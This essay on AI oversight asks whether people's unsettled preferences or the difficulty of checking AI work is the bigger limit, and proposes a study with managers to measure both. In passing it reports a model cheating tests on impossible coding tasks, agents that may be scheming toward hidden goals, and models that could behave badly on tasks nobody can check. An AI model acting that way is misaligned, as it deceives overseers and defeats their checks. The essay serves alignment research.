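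His main evidence comes from a Las Vegas casino, where he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people a choice between two bets. One gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Each bet is worth nine chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when asked the lowest price they would sell each bet for, about 88 per cent put a higher price on the long shot. So did 87 per cent of the people who had chosen the safer bet.

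Slovic's explanation is that people setting a price start from the amount they could win, while people making a choice pay more attention to the odds. Economists who set out to discredit the finding got the same result. In a later experiment, about 90 per cent of these reversals arose because the form of the question changed the answer, and only 10 per cent because people's preferences were circular.

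If people judge reports in the same way, a colleague might choose the memo over the thematic report but score the report higher when rating each separately. A developer who treated either answer as the colleague's real preference would be partly measuring the effect of how the question was asked. In a 2006 book, also called *The Construction of Preference*, Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people sometimes construct preferences on the spot from whatever cues are available, even when those cues are misleading.

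*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports something similar when people graded AI output. Nine practitioners used EvalGen, a tool that helps people write automatic checks for a language model's answers. The model had to pick out the names in 100 tweets. The practitioners marked its answers good or bad and chose the criteria for the checks.

As they graded, five of the nine practitioners wanted to add criteria for faults they hadn't expected, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them had required every item the model picked out to be a proper noun, but after seeing more answers they wanted to require this of only most items. Another hadn't considered whether the model could list "Nike" when the tweet said "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift.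 People need criteria in order to grade, but they find some of them by grading, so they can't complete the list beforehand.

The study is limited as evidence about intent because Shankar and colleagues supplied the task. The practitioners had no use for the names and had to imagine what purpose a good answer would serve, whereas the product manager at least knows who is coming on Thursday. The two practitioners may also have moved from "all" to "most" because they lowered their standard to what the model could do.

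### Do criteria keep changing?

Szymanski and colleagues found criteria drift in both nutrition and maths teaching. The maths teachers, like the dietitians, wrote no criteria about visual formatting until they had read the AI-written answers, and then wrote an average of 1.8 each. Some of the new criteria copied the answers. After reading an answer that began by telling the user a cereal was a poor choice, a dietitian required answers to say "right away" whether a food was ideal. Szymanski and colleagues ask whether people who add criteria this way are refining their standards or overfitting them to the few examples they have just seen.

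Stated priorities also leave out a lot. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared how much 1,396 people said they cared about seven qualities of AI responses with how they rated 29,347 responses. Features the survey hadn't mentioned, such as length, formatting and the language of refusals, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as textual signs of the seven qualities. People may not have formed a view about length until they saw a long answer, or they may already have had one that the survey didn't ask about.

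Other work suggests that criteria can settle. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), experts edited draft criteria for a chatbot and compared its answers with an LLM judge's scores. When they used the chatbot themselves, they found some usability problems, but the criteria needed no major structural changes.

Ratings may change even when the criteria stay the same. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each round had six ideas from an AI system and one written by a person. The human idea was the same both times, though the researchers didn't know it would be. The changes in their ratings of it had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but the weight they gave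 to qualities such as originality and clarity stayed much the same.

This fits the view that the problem is checking at least as well as it fits the view that the problem is unsettled intent. The researchers seem to have known what they valued but to have been inconsistent in judging how much of it the idea had. Their average rating rose by only 0.44 points, which could be due to chance, so there is little sign of a general change in standards. But the study couldn't have detected new criteria, because everyone scored the ideas on the same eight qualities.

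Zhang and colleagues also tuned an AI evaluator to the first round of ratings and used it to choose ideas for the second. The new ideas seemed better, but the gain disappeared after the researchers adjusted for changes in how people rated the unchanged idea. This adjustment is imprecise because it relies on only one idea per person. Still, a developer who tunes a system to one round of ratings may be fitting it partly to how people happened to rate that day.

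Psychologists disagree about how far people construct their preferences. Simonson, in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, argues that much of the evidence for construction reflects people's difficulty in judging absolute values and trade-offs, which leads them to rely on whatever comparisons are available. On this view, a shopper could have a lasting preference about pillows and still not know whether "medium" will suit her until she tries one. A reply to Simonson, *Preference construction and preference stability*, argues that stable preferences are compatible with construction.

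The distinction matters for oversight because a draft can reveal an existing preference, but if there isn't one yet, the draft may determine what it becomes. Slovic reports that the gambling reversals finally disappeared in experimental markets where people chose repeatedly, got feedback and paid heavily for inconsistency. A manager who commissions the same report every month may therefore come to know what she wants, but one who needs a single memo doesn't get that practice.

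### People who can't tell whether they got it

Unsettled intent can't explain failures where the goal is clear from the start. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) considers AI agents that do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. The research has to estimate the probability that the next generation of agents is not scheming, meaning that it isn't pursuing a hidden objective. The overseer knows that this estimate should be accurate, but nobody can safely check it by putting the new agents to work and seeing what they do.

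Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp if experts reliably agree on the right answer, as with a mathematical proof, and fuzzy if it has no clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, most people can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even if they can't say exactly how. The dangerous tasks are fuzzy ones on which human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding what tests of a weaker model imply about a stronger one.

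Combining evidence is another such task. Suppose an overseer thinks an agent is as likely to be scheming as not, and then reads ten papers. Each reports a result that is twice as likely if the agent isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming are now 1,024 to 1 (2¹⁰). If they all rest on one doubtful assumption, they may provide little more evidence than one paper, and the odds would be about 2 to 1. The chance of scheming would then be about 33 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, even though every paper reported its result correctly.

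Human researchers make these errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be harder to catch in AI research. Training rewards agents for work that people approve, so the remaining mistakes are likely to be ones reviewers miss. Copies of the same model may all make the same mistake, and they can produce more research than anyone has time to review carefully. Eventually their arguments may be too difficult for people to follow. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but a mistaken safety assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

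This argument is mainly about future systems. As evidence from current ones, Bowkis and colleagues mention that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45 per cent of its attempts at impossible coding tasks. They also say many of today's errors are relatively easy to catch, so the figure shows that agents produce misleading work but not that reviewers will miss it.

In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates kinds of research by how people evaluate them. Some work aims to improve a number, such as a model's score on a test. In what he calls normal science, people can run further experiments and check predictions. In conceptual research, such as identifying new threats or planning an overall safety strategy, they can only think and argue about the work. He is fairly optimistic about evaluating experimental alignment research, because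 people have a good record of judging similar work in physics and biology. He worries most about conceptual research, where disagreements tend to last.

Carlsmith also points out that an overseer can evaluate the process behind the work as well as the work itself. A scientist may trust a colleague's result partly because she knows he is trying to get it right. With an AI system, she would need other evidence, such as tests of how its behaviour carries over from tasks people can check to tasks they can't, or a study of its internal workings.

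Carlsmith's essay also gives some support to the view that intent is the problem. He notes that human researchers disagree about which existing alignment research is good, which makes it unclear whose standard "top expert" work should meet. Some of this disagreement is probably about facts that nobody can check yet, but some may be about what the research should achieve, and better checking wouldn't settle that.

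### Is checking easier than producing?

Checking may be easier than it looks. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk he gave while at OpenAI, Leike (2023) argued that evaluating something is usually easier than producing it. Spectators can tell who is winning a match without being able to play well, and customers can choose between smartphones without knowing how to build one. He accepted exceptions, such as telling whether a signature is genuine, which is harder than signing your own name. But he thought the rule held for academic research, including alignment research.

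The match and smartphone examples rest on different assumptions about intent. The rules of the game determine who won, whatever the spectators want. The customer has to decide what she wants from a phone, so the smartphone example works only if she can form a preference by comparing the phones in the shop.

For work that people can't evaluate alone, Leike suggested training models in stages to help them. A person who would struggle to find a bug in a large program can often confirm one that someone else points out. Developers could therefore train a model to point out bugs, with people checking each claim, and then use it to help people judge whole programs. A model trained with that help could assist with still harder work. But it is hard to know when to trust the assistant. Leike warned that a model might learn to recognise tasks that nobody can check properly and behave in unintended ways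 on them.

He also described a way to measure whether such help works. Researchers add a subtle fault to some real AI answers. Each evaluator sees either the original or the faulty version, with or without an AI assistant, and looks for a fault. In an earlier experiment with summaries, people found more faults when a model gave them written critiques, though Leike called the effect subtle.

He wants machines to do all the mental work of evaluation so that people can concentrate on expressing their preferences. He added that this is "actually very hard" in a complex setting. If the plan succeeds, unsettled intent will therefore be the main remaining limit.

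### Each remedy needs help from the other

An AI system can help the manager decide what she wants by showing her a draft memo and a draft report and asking which is closer to what she needs. The drafts may remind her of something she wouldn't have thought to write down. But she may also start to want whatever they contain, like the dietitian who turned one answer's opening into a rule for all answers. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) brings together research suggesting that people's preferences depend on the tools they use and on how others ask about them.

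An intent that she settles this way may not last. Simon et al. (2008) concluded that people construct preferences for the decision in front of them, without committing to those preferences in later decisions. An AI system that remembers the manager's answers about Thursday's memo could apply them next month even if she no longer agrees with them.

AI checkers can accept most of the faulty work they review. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 language models judged one another's feedback on 366 faulty programs. Most accepted over 96 per cent of the correct feedback but typically rejected less than 25 per cent of the incorrect feedback. Suppose 20 out of 100 reports are faulty. A checker that accepted 96 per cent of the good reports and rejected 25 per cent of the faulty ones would catch only five of the 20, and about 16 per cent of the reports it accepted would still be faulty. Newer models may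 do better.

Even an assistant that never missed a factual error would need to know what the work was meant to do. Leike describes a bug as a place where the code doesn't do "the thing that you actually intended to do". An assistant can check the memo's count of pricing complaints against the transcripts, but it can't tell whether leaving out the cost of dropping the feature is a fault unless it knows what the directors need. Telling it what they need may not be enough, since the LLM judge in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* usually kept its verdict when researchers reversed the criterion.

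Dividing the work into smaller pieces helps only if each piece is easier to judge than the whole. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of deciding how relevant one experiment is to whether an agent is scheming. That question is smaller than whether the agent is safe, but experts could still disagree about it.

### Why existing experiments can't decide

In Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment, every question had a correct option. In tests with simulated users, a researcher writes the intent before the session starts, so the user can't realise halfway through that she wanted something else. When the work fails, the researcher can conclude only that the system didn't ask what the user wanted, did the work badly or didn't check it. The scores therefore don't show how often real users change their minds.

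Leike's trial has the same limit, because whoever adds the fault has already decided that it is a fault. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing oversight methods by sandwiching, or on finished research projects whose results came out after the model's training cutoff. These tests measure checking well because they have known answers, but for the same reason they can't show how often people don't know what they want.

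The studies of criteria drift by Shankar and colleagues and by Szymanski and colleagues examined how people's criteria changed, but did not measure how many faults people missed when applying them. A practitioner who changes a criterion after ten answers may also have overlooked errors in all ten.

### A test that could

A better test would use people with real requests who will use the results. Suppose researchers recruit 100 managers who each need a set of interviews summarised for a meeting. The test would have six steps:

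1. Each manager writes a request and lists the criteria for judging the result, marking those that would be reasons to reject it.
2. The manager reads four finished summaries, accepts or rejects each one, and notes any faults.
3. The manager revises the criteria and gives a new verdict on each summary, naming the new or altered criterion behind any change.
4. Independent experts check the same summaries against the transcripts and the manager's revised criteria, without seeing the verdicts.
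5. The manager reads the experts' list of faults and gives a third verdict, saying which faults they had missed and which they had seen but didn't mind.
6. After the meeting, the manager says whether the summary they used was right for it and, if not, why.

The experts should report only factual errors, faulty reasoning and failures to meet the manager's own criteria. Otherwise they might replace the manager's intent with the conventions of their profession. They also need plenty of time, because some faults are hard to find only when the reader is in a hurry.

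| What researchers measure | Prediction if unsettled intent is the main limit | Prediction if checking is the main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Important criteria changed after reading the summaries | Many | Few |
| Verdicts changed because of a new or altered criterion | Many | Few |
| Faults the experts found that the manager had missed | Few | Many |
| Verdicts changed after reading the experts' list | Few | Many |
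| Main reason for regret after the meeting | The summary met the criteria, but they were the wrong ones | The summary had a fault that nobody had noticed |

The 100 managers would give 400 verdicts in step 2. If they changed 60 because they revised their criteria and 20 because they had missed faults, unsettled intent would have caused three times as many changes as the difficulty of checking. Some summaries could have both problems, and a changed verdict would then count toward whichever step came first. Half the managers should therefore read the experts' list before they revise their criteria.

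People also give different answers when asked the same question twice. To allow for this, another group of managers should list their criteria twice without reading summaries in between. Only changes beyond that group's would count as an effect of seeing the work.

The researchers could test for steering at the same time by randomly giving half the managers summaries in the form of short memos that recommend a decision, and the other half summaries in the form of long thematic reports. If both groups ended up with similar criteria, the summaries probably helped them discover what they needed. If each group mostly wanted the format it had read, the summaries probably shaped what they wanted. In that case, an AI system that settles people's intent by showing them drafts would also partly determine that intent.

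Testing one kind of task wouldn't settle the question, because the balance between unsettled intent and difficulty of checking probably depends on the work. Managers may catch most faults in a summary of interviews but few in a statistical analysis of 40,000 survey responses. If they changed 20 verdicts on the summaries and 80 on the analyses because they had missed faults, but changed 60 on each because they had new criteria, checking would be the larger problem for the analyses. If both numbers rose with the harder task, overseers would need more help with both problems.

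The experts will miss some faults themselves. Researchers could estimate how many by adding known faults to some summaries, as in Leike's trial. For research too difficult for experts to judge reliably, they could use finished projects, as Bowkis and colleagues suggest. Scientists would write down what would convince them, read several AI-written analyses, revise their criteria, and then learn what the original project found. This would extend the test to questions that were once hard and now have answers, but not to the arguments that worry Bowkis and colleagues most, which no person could ever follow.
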